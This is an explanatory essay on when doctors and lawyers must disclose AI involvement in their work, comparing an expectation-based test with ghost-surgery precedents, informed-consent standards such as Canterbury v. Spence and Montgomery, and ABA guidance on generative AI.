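# Expectation-based tests for when AI involvement in a decision must be disclosed

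## What an expectation-based test asks

Doctors, lawyers and other professionals now use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that the people they serve often assume a human does. Ethicists and lawyers disagree about when professionals must disclose this. One answer is an expectation-based test, which requires them to disclose AI involvement in any part of the work that the person affected reasonably expects a human to do. Much of the debate concerns medicine, particularly radiology, the specialty that reads X-rays and other scans. Radiology accounts for most of the AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared.

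*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Rodriguez 2026), a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, begins with a patient waiting for an MRI result. A doctor the patient trusts explains that there is no tumour and signs the report. Weeks later the patient finds out that an algorithm the doctor never mentioned had ruled out cancer. Nothing in the story suggests that the finding was wrong, so any complaint the patient has is about having relied on a doctor's judgement and received an algorithm's.

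### The four steps

The test turns that complaint into a rule. A professional must disclose AI involvement when all of the following hold:

1. The person affected has an expectation about who or what decides.
2. The expectation is reasonable.
3. The actual process departs from it.
4. Nobody has told the person about the departure.

All four seem to hold in Rodriguez's story, but a small change to the facts would make any one of them fail.

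If the patient assumed that computers read all scans these days, the algorithm was no surprise, and the test does not require the doctor to disclose it. A patient who never thought about who reads scans is a harder case. People have many expectations they have never put into words, and someone who would be astonished to hear that no doctor looked at the scan probably expected all along that one had. This can be an expectation even though the scan had already been read when the doctor walked in. As Basu points out in *The Ethics of Expectations*, people have expectations about the past as well as the future, such as expecting that it rained last night.

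The second step fails if the patient believed that the doctor in the room had studied every image without any software being involved, because an MRI scanner needs a computer to produce an image and a radiologist whom the patient never meets usually reads it. But the patient could still reasonably expect that some doctor had read the scan, and the test requires only that more modest expectation.

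Now suppose the algorithm marked two suspicious spots, and a radiologist then read the whole scan, dismissed both and reached an independent conclusion. AI was involved, but a human made the finding, as the patient expected. In practice, the radiologist's conclusion is often less independent. Rodriguez describes systems that sort the radiologist's queue, flag suspected abnormalities and anchor first impressions. A radiologist who opens a scan that the software has placed at the bottom of the queue, with nothing marked on it, may look less hard. Whether this departs from what the patient expected depends on how much the software can influence the finding before it counts as making the decision.

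The last step fails if the hospital explained beforehand that software would read the scan and a doctor would pass on the result. It is less clear that a line deep in an admission form would have the same effect, because patients who don't read it will expect the same thing as before.

This fourth step also shows how modest the test is. *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* (2023), a set of course notes from Pomona College, explains that in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of promises, someone who has promised must do what the other person expects, while outside promises it can be enough to warn the other person that the expectation is mistaken. An expectation-based test treats the doctor as someone who has made no promise, so the doctor may use the algorithm as long as the patient is not left with a false impression.

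### Two senses of "expect"

Basu gives the example of a teacher who expects students to do the reading before class, does not believe that they will, and plans the lesson accordingly. This is not odd, because the teacher has a normative expectation, which is a belief about what one is entitled to from another person, whether or not one predicts it. It would be very odd to expect rain tomorrow without believing that it will rain, because that expectation is predictive, a belief about what will happen.

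The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes a view on which a failed prediction warrants disappointment, while a failed normative expectation can warrant a sense of betrayal. In an example it borrows from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, a colleague misjudges quantities, always brings too much lunch to work, and lets you eat the leftovers. If the colleague one day brings less, you go hungry but have no grievance. But if the two of you enjoy eating together, and the colleague has described tomorrow's lunch and heard how much you look forward to it, you may fairly want an apology. For Hawley, the difference is whether the colleague has made a commitment. In the case of the scan, it is likewise unclear whether the doctor, by taking the patient on, committed to having a doctor do the reasoning, or whether patients have merely grown used to doctors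 doing it.

A test based on what a person "reasonably expects" can give opposite answers depending on whether the phrase means what the person predicts or what they believe they are owed. For example, a patient who follows the news might predict that software will read the scan but believe a doctor should still examine it properly. The predictive sense requires no disclosure, because events match the prediction, but the normative sense requires the doctor to tell the patient. Another patient might assume that a radiologist reads every scan, but not feel entitled to one and be content with any competent reader. In that case, the predictive sense requires disclosure and the normative sense does not.

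On the predictive reading, an expectation is a forecast of how others will behave. Breakey, a philosopher at Griffith University in Australia, argues that some common expectations of this kind can create a duty to conform to them, even where nobody has tacitly consented and nobody is returning a favour. Part of the reason is that people plan around what they predict. But if a duty rests on predictions, a practice that changes people's expectations can remove the duty, which critics call the circularity objection. A normative expectation can survive a change in practice, but its defender has to show that the entitlement exists.

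The meaning of "normative expectation" varies between fields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) explains that Cristina Bicchieri, writing on social norms, uses the term for a belief about what *other people* think ought to be done. In her terms, a patient's own conviction that a doctor ought to read the scan would be a "personal normative belief". The disclosure debate needs the broader sense, which includes such convictions, because a patient can feel entitled to a human reader without any view about what other people think.

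### Whose expectation counts

The first of the four steps is to establish what a particular patient believes, and the second is to decide whether that belief is reasonable. These two steps could be merged by basing the test on what a reasonable person in the patient's position would expect. A test based on the individual's expectation protects a patient who has told the doctor that she came to this clinic because its radiologists read every scan themselves. But it also requires doctors to find out what each patient believes, which a busy clinic will do badly. A reasonable-person test lets a hospital adopt one policy for everybody, but it sometimes requires telling people what they already know, and sometimes fails to protect a patient whose unusual expectation had a good basis.

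A hospital also can't determine what a reasonable person would expect just by surveying patients. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, calls the law's reasonable person "inherently a moralized standard", meaning that someone has to judge from data about what actual people care about what a reasonable person should care about. Cohen is writing about which information matters to patients, but the same point applies to what they expect.

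The two senses also differ in what makes an expectation reasonable. A prediction is reasonable if the evidence supports it, and Basu notes that it would be inappropriate to expect rain on a 5% chance. Evidence about what is likely does not settle whether a normative expectation is reasonable. If every clinic in a city quietly stopped having doctors read scans, it would become unreasonable to predict a human reader, but it might still be reasonable to think that patients were owed one, depending on what the doctor had said or agreed to and what a doctor's role involves.

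### Disclosure, consent and explanation

Disclosure means telling the affected person that AI is involved. It is different from asking permission or explaining how the system works, though the three are easily confused. In the scan case, the doctor would disclose the AI's involvement by telling the patient, "A computer program read your scan." To seek consent, the doctor would have to ask beforehand whether the patient agreed to a program reading the scan, and be prepared to accept a refusal. To explain the result, the doctor would have to tell the patient why the program judged the scan to be clear.

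A duty to disclose can exist without the other two. Rodriguez's proposed rule, for instance, requires doctors to acknowledge AI's part in a judgement but gives patients no veto, no right to a human-only alternative and no technical explanation. Cohen likewise separates whether doctors must tell patients that AI helped guide a treatment decision from how much detail they must give.

Refusal depends on disclosure, because patients cannot refuse a system they do not know about. How far a right to refuse should extend is a separate question. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, distinguishes a weak right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning that a system performs entirely from a strong right to refuse any that involves a system. A person could accept the expectation-based test and reject both versions of the right.

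Explanation is harder to supply. In *Levels of explicability for medical artificial intelligence*, Ursin, Lindner and colleagues (2023) observe that more accurate systems are often more opaque, so the system a patient would most want may be the one whose results are hardest to trace. Hatherley points out that a doctor who discloses the use of an opaque system still cannot give the reasoning behind its output. Disclosure will therefore do little to reassure patients whose main worry is that nobody can explain why their scan was judged clear.

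Hatherley also points out that it may be admirable for a doctor to mention the software, but a doctor who doesn't mention it has not necessarily done something wrong. The expectation-based test makes the stronger claim that saying nothing about it is wrong when the four conditions hold.

### Decision support and delegation

Whether a process differs from what a patient expects depends largely on what the software does. Decision support is software that informs a professional's judgement without replacing it. Hatherley's example is a system that estimates how likely an intensive-care patient is to die within 30 days. Doctors have used such aids for years. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) lists automatic readers of electrocardiograms, rule-based risk classifiers and summaries from the reference service UpToDate as examples, and notes that doctors do not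 usually discuss them with patients.

Delegation means giving another person or a system part of a judgement that the professional undertook to make. A doctor who passes on an algorithm's all-clear for a scan that no human has looked at has delegated the reading. Some products are designed for this. Cohen describes IDx-DR, which the FDA allowed onto the market in 2018 to screen for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. It gives a primary care practice one of two recommendations, either to refer the patient to a specialist or to screen again in 12 months, and no clinician needs to interpret the image.

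Plenty of software falls in between. Cohen observes that a hospital can present the same recommendation as mere information or as a default that is awkward to depart from, for example because the doctor must record the departure, consult a colleague or go before a committee. An insurer might agree to pay only for the option that the software recommends. The doctor formally decides in all these arrangements. Cohen argues that the more automatically doctors adopt a recommendation, the more the system resembles a substitute for the doctor, and that the resemblance weakens when the recommendation is one input among many. It seems right to apply the third step the same way, because a signature on a report is poor evidence that a human decided anything.

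The kind of work also matters. Cohen suggests that patients arguably have a stronger "expectation of exclusivity" about surgery than about forming a recommendation. If so, the same share of AI involvement might violate a patient's expectations in surgery but not in a recommendation.

The expectation-based test does not determine what doctors may delegate to AI. Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that human clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They would reserve for clinicians the tasks of weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and taking responsibility for the outcome. A doctor who openly delegated those tasks to AI would pass the test but, in their view, still be practising badly.

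### The legal starting point and the rival positions

In the United States, a patient who complains of being kept in the dark will usually look to the law of informed consent. Cohen sets out what the patient has to prove:

- the doctor failed to disclose a specific risk that the governing standard required the doctor to disclose;
- that risk materialised;
- the failure caused the outcome, in that the patient, or a prudent person in the same position, would have chosen differently if told;
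- no exception, such as an emergency, excuses the silence.

Rodriguez's patient would lose such a claim if the scan was clear, because no risk has materialised. Even if the algorithm had missed a tumour, the patient would have to show that a warning would have changed the decision, perhaps by prompting a request for a second reading. Some states confine the doctrine to surgery and other invasive procedures, which could exclude reading a scan. An expectation-based test mainly affects the first element, what a doctor has to disclose, so a court could adopt it and still award most patients no damages.

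Three other positions compete with the expectation-based test. The reasonable-patient test requires disclosure when AI's involvement is material, meaning that it would matter to a reasonable patient's decision to accept or refuse care. Fixed statutory duties require disclosure of the uses a legislature has listed, regardless of what anyone expects. The third position, which Hatherley defends for decision-support systems, is that clinicians have no general duty to disclose their use of AI.

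## The case for the test: patients are entitled to know who decides

The best legal support for an expectation-based test comes from cases about surgery, none of which involves AI. In each case, a patient agreed to have one person operate, but someone else did some or all of the surgery. Judges let these patients sue, in some cases without proof that anyone had operated badly, because the patients had never agreed to have that other person operate.

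### The surgeon who was not there

The clearest example is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983). In May 1977 Thomas Perna consulted Michael Pirozzi, a urologist who had treated him before, and Pirozzi recommended surgery to remove kidney stones. Perna testified that he asked for Pirozzi to operate, and none of the doctors directly contradicted him. Pirozzi practised with two other doctors, Del Gaizo and Ciccone. The three shared all their patients, described themselves as a team, and decided just before each operation who would perform it. They did not tell patients this, although they would honour a request for a particular surgeon. Nothing suggested that Perna knew of the custom.

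Two days before the operation, Ciccone told Perna that two members of the group would be present, but did not discuss which of them would operate. The next day Perna signed a consent form that authorised Pirozzi and unnamed "assistants" to treat him. Del Gaizo then performed the operation with Ciccone's help, while Pirozzi was off duty. Neither knew that the form named only Pirozzi. Perna learned who had operated on him when he returned to hospital with complications in June.

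A jury found for the doctors. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly restricted the evidence, so it never decided whether the three doctors were liable. But it set out the law for the retrial, and it distinguished the doctors who operated from the one who stayed away.

If Perna had consented only to Pirozzi, then the other two surgeons had touched him without consent, which is battery. A patient who sues for battery does not have to prove that the surgeons fell below professional standards or even harmed him. A jury could award nominal damages for a faultless operation. It could also compensate the patient for the anguish of finding out later and, in an appropriate case, award punitive damages.

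Pirozzi had not touched the patient, so the claim against him was that he had broken his agreement to operate and his duty of loyalty. The court classed this as malpractice and compared it to operating on the wrong part of the body. Unlike battery, this claim would normally require the patient to show that the breach caused some damage.

The court held that a patient who consents to surgery by a chosen surgeon "has every right to expect that surgeon, not another, to operate". The Pernas did not argue that the doctors had hidden a risk, or that Perna would have refused the operation if he had known more. The lack of these arguments would have seriously weakened an informed-consent claim, but it did not matter here.

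This is a normative expectation. Someone who knew the group's habits might have hesitated to predict that Pirozzi would operate, but the court did not accept those habits as a defence. The doctors could have avoided the problem by explaining them to the patient. The court said that a patient can agree to let any member of a group operate, or a trainee under supervision. Like the expectation-based test, then, the duty is modest, because a surgeon who tells the patient about the substitution beforehand and gets the patient's agreement has done nothing wrong. It asks for slightly more than the test does, since it requires agreement as well as disclosure.

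The court relied partly on a 1982 opinion by the American Medical Association's Judicial Council, which called undisclosed substitution a "deceit". To distinguish help from substitution, the council said that a surgeon may use assistants as far as the operation reasonably requires. But if the surgeon merely assists a trainee, even while present throughout, the trainee has become the operating surgeon and the patient has to know.

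### Sharing out an operation

Surgeons more often share an operation with a colleague than miss it altogether. In *Grabowski v. Quigley* (1996), a case in the Superior Court of Pennsylvania, Edward Grabowski had agreed to back surgery by Matthew Quigley. Staff put Grabowski under anaesthetic at 8:15 in the morning and started paging Quigley twenty minutes later. Quigley was in another county. The doctors could have woken Grabowski and explained, but they chose to have a colleague, Julian Bailes, begin without Quigley at 10:20. Quigley arrived at 11:25 and the operation finished at 12:30, so Bailes had covered half of the operating time. Grabowski found this out from his medical records.

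The doctors argued that Grabowski had expected Quigley to have some help, and that Bailes had merely assisted. They also pointed to the consent form, which described surgery under the direction of "Dr. Quigley, et al". Grabowski said he had read the handwritten "et al" as "ETOL" and hadn't known what it meant. The court sent his claims for battery and breach of contract to trial. His negligence claim failed because he had no expert witness, but he did not need one for battery, because an operation can be unauthorised even if it is performed perfectly.

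In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), decided by the Supreme Court of Oklahoma, the undisclosed helper was not a doctor. Mary Kirk, a gynaecologist, recommended a keyhole hysterectomy to Dana Hurley and asked Art Bowen to assist. Bowen was a certified surgical technician and licensed practical nurse who had helped Kirk with 40 to 50 operations. They worked on opposite sides of the patient. Bowen cut and cauterised tissue on the right while Kirk held the uterus taut, then they swapped roles for the left. During the operation one of them perforated Hurley's ureter, the tube that carries urine from the kidney to the bladder. Kirk denied that Bowen had done it, though he had initially admitted it.

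The consent form had a section for naming anyone who would perform "significant surgical task(s)", and Kirk had left it blank. Kirk and Bowen described Bowen as an extension of the surgeon's hands, while Hurley thought Bowen had performed half the operation. The court held that Kirk had a duty to disclose Bowen's involvement, and left a jury to decide whether the undisclosed risk had caused the injury.

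The Oklahoma court reached this result differently from New Jersey's, by treating the case as one of informed consent, which in Oklahoma requires doctors to disclose every risk likely to affect the patient's decision. Its statement of the issue refers to a non-doctor performing significant parts of the surgery and "thereby subjecting the patient to a heightened risk of injury". Towards the end, the court put the duty more broadly, writing that physicians do not have "carte blanche" to hand their work to people who are not doctors, and that the duty to inform is wide enough to cover "who" will perform significant parts of a procedure. This broader wording supports the expectation-based test, though a sceptic could rely on the earlier wording to read the duty as one to disclose heightened risk.

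A related dispute concerns surgeons who book two operations for the same time. Cohen distinguishes two versions. In overlapping surgery, the lead surgeon leaves a qualified colleague to finish the noncritical parts of one operation and moves on to the next. In concurrent surgery, the lead surgeon may be responsible for critical parts of two operations at the same time. Concurrent surgery received wide attention after the *Boston Globe* investigated surgeons at Massachusetts General Hospital in 2015 who might move back and forth between patients without telling them.

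Overlapping surgery is easier to defend, because few patients would insist that a senior surgeon close every incision. But surgeons decide which parts of an operation are critical, and patients might well draw the line elsewhere if asked. The American Medical Association's 1982 opinion does not settle the matter either. It allows as much assistance as the operation reasonably requires, and it is debatable whether that includes assistance needed only because the surgeon has started another operation.

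### From surgeons to software

*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* builds a rule for AI on these foundations. Rodriguez argues that courts already treat the identity and role of the decision-maker as important to a patient's autonomy when one surgeon replaces another, when a trainee takes part, and when a hospital outsources a diagnostic reading. If patients are entitled to know about those people, Rodriguez reasons, they are also entitled to know when a nonhuman system has materially shaped the judgement they receive.

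These three situations do not support the conclusion equally well. The substituted surgeon and the trainee both appear in *Perna*, a case about surgery. The outsourced reading is much more like the use of AI in radiology, since the patient receives a judgement and nobody touches them. However, courts have said less about such judgements. Cohen remarks that informed-consent cases seldom concern diagnosis, as opposed to surgery or other physical procedures.

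Rodriguez's proposed Algorithmic Disclosure Rule requires only that patients be told when AI goes from being a background tool to a meaningful participant in a diagnostic or treatment judgement. Rodriguez would implement it through professional guidance, hospital governance, regulators' labelling requirements and patient decision aids, and would later extend it from imaging to pathology, cancer care and clinical decision support in general.

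How much doctors must disclose depends on when software stops being a background tool and becomes a participant in the decision. Software that sharpens an image is presumably a tool, and software that drafts the radiologist's conclusion is presumably a participant. Software that sets the order in which the radiologist opens scans is harder to classify. A hospital might call that scheduling, but Rodriguez counts it among the ways that AI guides a radiologist's attention. If the rule covers anything that guides attention, doctors will have to disclose a great deal of software.

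Rodriguez's argument formally belongs to the rival reasonable-patient test, because it presents nonhuman judgement as a material fact under *Canterbury v. Spence*, the leading case for that test. But much of the argument's force comes from expectations. The patient trusted a doctor to reason on their behalf, and the law assumes the doctor did. Rodriguez calls what is at stake "evaluative legitimacy", meaning the patient's right to know who or what exercised authority over their care. A patient could have that right without being able to show that knowing would have changed anything, so the argument fits an expectation-based test at least as well.

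### Silence that misleads

One argument for disclosure does not depend on precedent. Ursin and colleagues have argued that a doctor's silence about AI can deceive patients. A doctor who says "I looked at your scan" when only software has done so is lying. A doctor who signs the report and tells the patient the result is clear has said nothing false, but patients usually take the signature to mean that a doctor did the work. If the doctor knows the patient will think so and could correct the mistake in one sentence, staying quiet takes advantage of a false belief that the doctor helped to create.

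Under an expectation-based test, a doctor's silence misleads only when it leaves a patient's reasonable but mistaken belief uncorrected. This answers the obvious objection that doctors stay silent about almost everything that goes into their advice. Nobody calls it deception when they don't mention the lecture or journal article that led them to prefer one drug over another, and patients have no particular beliefs about which articles their doctors read. Whether patients have beliefs about who reads their scans is an empirical question, and the strength of the deception argument depends on the answer.

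A busy doctor who has never thought about what patients assume can also mislead them unintentionally. LSU Law's *Ghost Surgery*, a page on secretly substituting surgeons, treats intentionally misleading a patient about the surgeon's identity as fraud, but adds that doing so unintentionally could still invalidate the patient's consent. Surgical patients are easy to mislead about this because they are unconscious. Patients whose scans are read in another room, often after they have gone home, are in much the same position because they see only the result.

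A patient can be deceived about who treats them even if they didn't choose a particular doctor. Pruski (2024), in *AI-Enhanced Healthcare*, explains that patients of Britain's National Health Service have no right to treatment by a specific doctor, although private patients may have a contract with one. But NHS patients can still assume that a suitably qualified practitioner will treat them. If a consultant surgeon let a skilled vet operate, the vet could face a claim of battery even if the operation went perfectly. Pruski also argues that doctors should be honest about who will care for a patient and how, and concludes that British patients seem to have a right to know about AI's role in at least some circumstances.

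The comparison with a vet helps the case for disclosure because most patients who have a scan are relying on the reader being a doctor, rather than on a named radiologist. But the comparison may not last. Vets have no recognised status that justifies their operating on people without explicit consent, but Pruski suggests that medical AI could acquire such a status for its use, as other medical devices have.

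### Questions that patients cannot ask

Patients who ask about AI already have some protection. Cohen thinks a doctor who falsely denied relying on AI might be liable for breach of informed consent, by analogy with cases in which doctors misrepresented their credentials to patients who had asked. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics (2025) that informed-consent law does not necessarily require doctors to disclose AI in most cases, but gave a direct question from the patient as one exception. But Cohen also mentions a court that rejected an informed-consent claim from a patient who had asked about a surgeon's qualifications and received a misleading answer, although the court suggested that the patient might sue for fraud.

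But as Cohen points out, few patients will know to ask. A rule that protects only those who ask therefore protects people who already suspect that AI is involved, and leaves out those with the firmest expectation of a human. Pirozzi's group had the same flaw in its arrangements. Its doctors would give patients the surgeon they requested, but a patient who had no idea that the surgeon might change had no reason to make a request. (Perna said that he made one anyway, and it didn't help.)

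Patients who know that AI was involved can ask whether a doctor agreed with the software, or get a second reading. They may also catch mistakes, including in routine paperwork. Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* discusses a disclosure framework whose authors argue that a patient who knows AI drafted an email may be more likely to question something odd in it. Similarly, a daughter who knows that AI summarized her mother's nursing notes may be more likely to check the summary and warn the next nurse about errors.

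By itself, this argument would require doctors to disclose too much. Patients cannot ask about anything that has not occurred to them, including how well the surgeon slept, but nobody thinks doctors must volunteer all of it. The argument must be combined with a way to identify the facts that patients should not have to guess, and reasonable expectations are one candidate.

It also supports a weaker form of disclosure than the argument from deception does. A notice in the waiting room saying the clinic uses AI to help interpret scans would give patients something to ask about. But a patient could read the notice and still leave believing a doctor had examined their scan. If that belief is false and the doctor knows the patient holds it, the notice has not removed the deception.

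### What lawyers must tell their clients

Lawyers also sell their judgement, and they have had to decide how much of the work a client expects them to do personally. *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law*, by Browning and Brescia, reprints Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association (ABA)'s 2024 guidance on generative AI. The ABA writes model rules and advisory opinions, while the states set the binding rules.

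The ABA's committee first limits what lawyers may delegate to AI. A lawyer may use AI output as a starting point for legal work, but may not rely on AI alone to advise clients, negotiate their claims or do anything else that needs a lawyer's personal judgement. Lawyers have more freedom with mechanical work. If a lawyer has checked a tool's summaries against a sample of contracts and found them accurate, the lawyer may not have to read every remaining contract. These limits concern competence, so telling the client about the AI would not excuse a lawyer who ignored them.

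Opinion 512 imposes no blanket duty to tell clients about AI use. Lawyers must answer truthfully if a client asks about AI, and must disclose it if their agreement with the client says so. They must raise the subject themselves in some circumstances, such as before entering confidential information into certain tools, when AI affects the fee, or when its output will influence a significant decision in the case. The committee adds that if a client hired a lawyer for that lawyer's particular skill and judgement, using AI without telling the client may breach their agreement or the client's reasonable expectations about how the lawyer will do the work. This is very nearly the expectation-based test, and it applies most clearly to a client in Perna's position, who chose a particular professional for a reason.

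The ABA's earlier opinions on outsourced work give expectations a smaller role. Formal Opinion 08-451 (2008) allows a lawyer to outsource legal work as long as the lawyer remains ultimately responsible for competent service, and adds that there is no single correct way to provide that service. If these were the only rules, clients would be entitled to competent work but would have no say in who did it.

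But the 2008 opinion also builds on one from 1988 about temporary lawyers. Under the 1988 opinion, a client who hires a firm implicitly accepts that the firm's own staff will work on the case, but not that an outsider will do so without the firm's close supervision, so the firm has to tell the client and get consent. What a client implicitly accepts is close to what the client reasonably expects. However, the 2008 opinion required consent mainly because outsourcing sends confidential information outside the firm. A lawyer who ran an AI tool entirely on the firm's own computers would avoid that problem, and any remaining duty to tell the client would need a different basis.

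### How far the surgical cases stretch

Cohen opens with a patient who has prostate cancer and must choose between surgery to remove the prostate and active surveillance (monitoring the tumour). An AI system recommends surgery based on the patient's age, tumour size and other details in the medical record. The doctor adopts the recommendation and carefully explains the operation, its benefits and risks, but does not mention the AI.

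This patient did not lose the chosen doctor the way Perna did. The doctor was in the room, gave the advice and could have rejected the software's recommendation. New Jersey's courts have been reluctant to extend *Perna* even to disputes over human surgeons when the chosen surgeon was present. In *Howard v. University of Medicine and Dentistry of New Jersey* (2002), a patient alleged that a surgeon had misrepresented his experience and credentials. The state's Supreme Court used a definition of ghost surgery from Lundmark's *Surgery by an Unauthorized Surgeon as a Battery* (1996) and found that the facts of *Perna* "simply are not helpful", because the surgeon had performed the operation himself. The patient could still claim a lack of informed consent.

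*Starozytnyk v. Reich*, a New Jersey case from 2005, is closer still to the use of AI as decision support. A patient consented to a spinal fusion by one surgeon, mistakenly believing that a particular vascular surgeon would assist. The patient had no proof that the substitution caused any injury. The trial judge found no claim for battery, breach of contract or breach of the surgeon's duty to the patient. If a mistake about who assists is not enough to support a claim, a patient who is mistaken about whether software assisted will struggle to rely on *Perna*.

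Cohen tries to defend the analogy with a case about diagnosis. A patient goes to see Dr. House, television's brilliant diagnostician, but a junior colleague makes the diagnosis and nobody tells the patient. Cohen thinks an informed-consent claim might succeed, at least in a state that does not limit the doctrine to surgery, though he admits that House's reputation helps. In another version, a urologist makes diagnostic recommendations about breast cancer without the patient knowing. Cohen worries that this seems wrong only because the urologist is probably incompetent at it, but he is not sure the sense of wrongdoing disappears if the urologist meets the normal standard of care.

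House's patient chose House, as Perna chose Pirozzi, whereas the urologist's patient expected only a suitable specialist. Most patients who have a scan are more like the urologist's patient, and for them *Hurley* may be the better precedent, because Hurley complained partly that Bowen was not a doctor. But that case depended on added risk. If the software reads scans as accurately as a radiologist, a patient cannot easily point to a heightened risk, so *Hurley* offers less support as the software becomes more accurate.

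*Perna* is limited in a different way, because battery requires touching and a program that reads a scan doesn't touch the patient. Only the claim against Pirozzi applies to diagnosis, and it depends on the doctor having agreed to do the work personally. Cohen also suggests that a court today might treat the facts of *Perna* as an ordinary breach of informed consent. Patients would then probably have to show that disclosure would have changed their decision, and the case would be much less useful to supporters of an expectation-based test.

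The cases apply most directly when a machine performs a significant part of an operation that a surgeon agreed to perform. After *Grabowski*, taking over partway would not necessarily help the surgeon. Cohen suggests that *Grabowski* might also be a good analogy when AI recommends the surgical technique and the surgeon then does the whole operation, since the patient again does not know who or what handled one part of the treatment. This seems a stretch, because Bailes operated on Grabowski for an hour, while the software would only give advice that the surgeon could ignore.

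In states that apply these duties outside surgery, the cases could more plausibly extend to a doctor who promises to read a scan personally but just passes on the software's answer. They do not cover software that marks suspicious spots for a radiologist who reads the whole scan, or the prostate recommendation if the doctor weighed it independently. Rodriguez's patient is a borderline case. The doctor signed a report on a judgement that an algorithm had made, which resembles Pirozzi accepting a patient and leaving the operation to others, but it isn't clear that the doctor ever agreed to read the scan.

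## The rival test: would AI's role matter to a reasonable patient?

The reasonable-patient test requires doctors to disclose AI involvement when it is material to a patient's decision about care. The patient must show that the information could have affected a choice, but doesn't have to show that the doctor promised to read a scan personally or that anyone expected a human to do the work. Courts developed the test in reaction to an older rule that let the medical profession decide what patients should hear.

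### What a reasonable doctor would say

The older rule is the professional standard, which requires a doctor to disclose what a reasonable doctor would customarily disclose. The Supreme Court of Kansas gave a classic statement of it in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), a case about a new technology. Irma Natanson had a mastectomy for breast cancer in 1955. As a precaution, her surgeon sent her to John Kline, a radiologist, for radiation from radioactive cobalt, which was far more powerful than ordinary X-rays. Natanson lost skin, cartilage and bone in parts of her chest. Kline testified that he had known of the danger and had taken a "calculated risk". Natanson and her husband said he had never mentioned any danger, and Kline could not recall doing so.

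A jury found for Kline and the hospital. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial, partly because the trial judge had not told the jury about a doctor's duty to warn. But it thought Natanson's lawyers went too far in proposing that doctors must reveal every hazard they know of, and it limited the duty to "those disclosures which a reasonable medical practitioner would make" in similar circumstances.

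The Kansas Medical Society supported a request for a rehearing. The Supreme Court of Kansas refused, with two judges dissenting, but explained when a patient needs expert evidence of medical custom. Once a jury knows what the doctor told the patient, experts must testify about whether a reasonable doctor would have said the same. Natanson did not need experts on this point because Kline had told her nothing about the risks.

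Unlike Kline, a doctor who explains an operation thoroughly and leaves out only the software has not been silent, so a court applying the professional standard would have to ask what other doctors disclose. Cohen pointed out in 2020 that this question is hard to answer for a technology doctors have only just started using. The nearest precedent is the simpler computer decision aids they have used for decades, and his impression is that few doctors mention those to patients. If he is right, the professional standard would allow doctors not to mention AI because they have generally not mentioned the earlier aids.

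### What a reasonable patient would want to know

The leading case for the reasonable-patient standard is *Canterbury v. Spence*, decided in 1972 by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old clerk-typist at the FBI when he developed severe pain between his shoulder blades. William Spence, a neurosurgeon, suspected a ruptured disc and recommended a laminectomy, an operation that removes part of a vertebra. Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, and Spence replied "not anymore than any other operation". The day after the surgery in February 1959, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches when the case came to trial in 1968.

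Spence testified that about 1% of laminectomies lead to paralysis even without a fall. He thought it was bad practice to tell patients this, because it might frighten them away from surgery they needed. The trial judge ended the case without letting the jury decide it, and the D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling. (Spence ultimately won, according to Valley News.)

The appeals court doubted that doctors had any real custom about what to disclose and worried that courts would mistake the lack of a custom for a custom of silence. More fundamentally, patients would have little control over their treatment if doctors decided what to tell them about it. The court therefore held that a risk is material when a reasonable person in the patient's position "would be likely to attach significance" to it in deciding whether to have the treatment.

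The court did not require doctors to disclose whatever the individual patient would have found important, because that would force them to guess. It took a similar approach to causation. A patient who has suffered a terrible injury will probably believe that they would have decided differently if warned, so a jury must ask what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided.

The D.C. Circuit also wrote of "information which the patient has every right to expect". New Jersey's Supreme Court used almost the same phrase in a different sense 11 years later, about Thomas Perna's chosen surgeon. Perna's right to expect Pirozzi depended on whether he had consented to surgery by Pirozzi alone, but Canterbury had a right to expect a warning because the risk bore on his decision, whatever he and Spence had agreed.

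According to Cohen, US states are split roughly evenly between the two standards, although in practice the difference can blur.

### Patients with unusual concerns

Courts in Australia and Britain went further than *Canterbury* by giving legal weight to the concerns of the individual patient. The High Court of Australia did so in *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992). Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since an injury at age nine. Christopher Rogers, an eye surgeon, advised that an operation would improve the eye's appearance and probably restore significant sight. The operation, in 1984, did not improve the eye, and Whitaker developed an inflammation called sympathetic ophthalmia in her good eye and lost all sight in it. The inflammation occurs about once in 14,000 such operations, or slightly more often after an earlier injury like Whitaker's. Rogers had operated with proper skill,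 but he had not warned her of this risk.

Whitaker had questioned her surgeon "incessantly" about complications and had asked whether something could cover her good eye during surgery. She had not asked whether operating on one eye could damage the other, and some doctors thought he needed to warn her only if she asked that exact question. The High Court found their opinion curious and upheld her award of $808,564. Under the test it adopted, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

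The UK Supreme Court adopted the same test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was diabetic, just over five feet tall and expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers have a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. Montgomery's obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not mention the risk because shoulder dystocia rarely causes the baby serious harm. Montgomery's son was stuck for 12 minutes, and the lack of oxygen caused cerebral palsy.

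McLellan testified that if she mentioned the risk to diabetic patients, they would all ask for a caesarean, which she did not think was in their interest. Her reason for staying silent was strong evidence that the information was material. The Scottish courts had nevertheless rejected the claim because they applied a professional standard and held that Montgomery's worries about the baby's size did not count as a question about specific risks.

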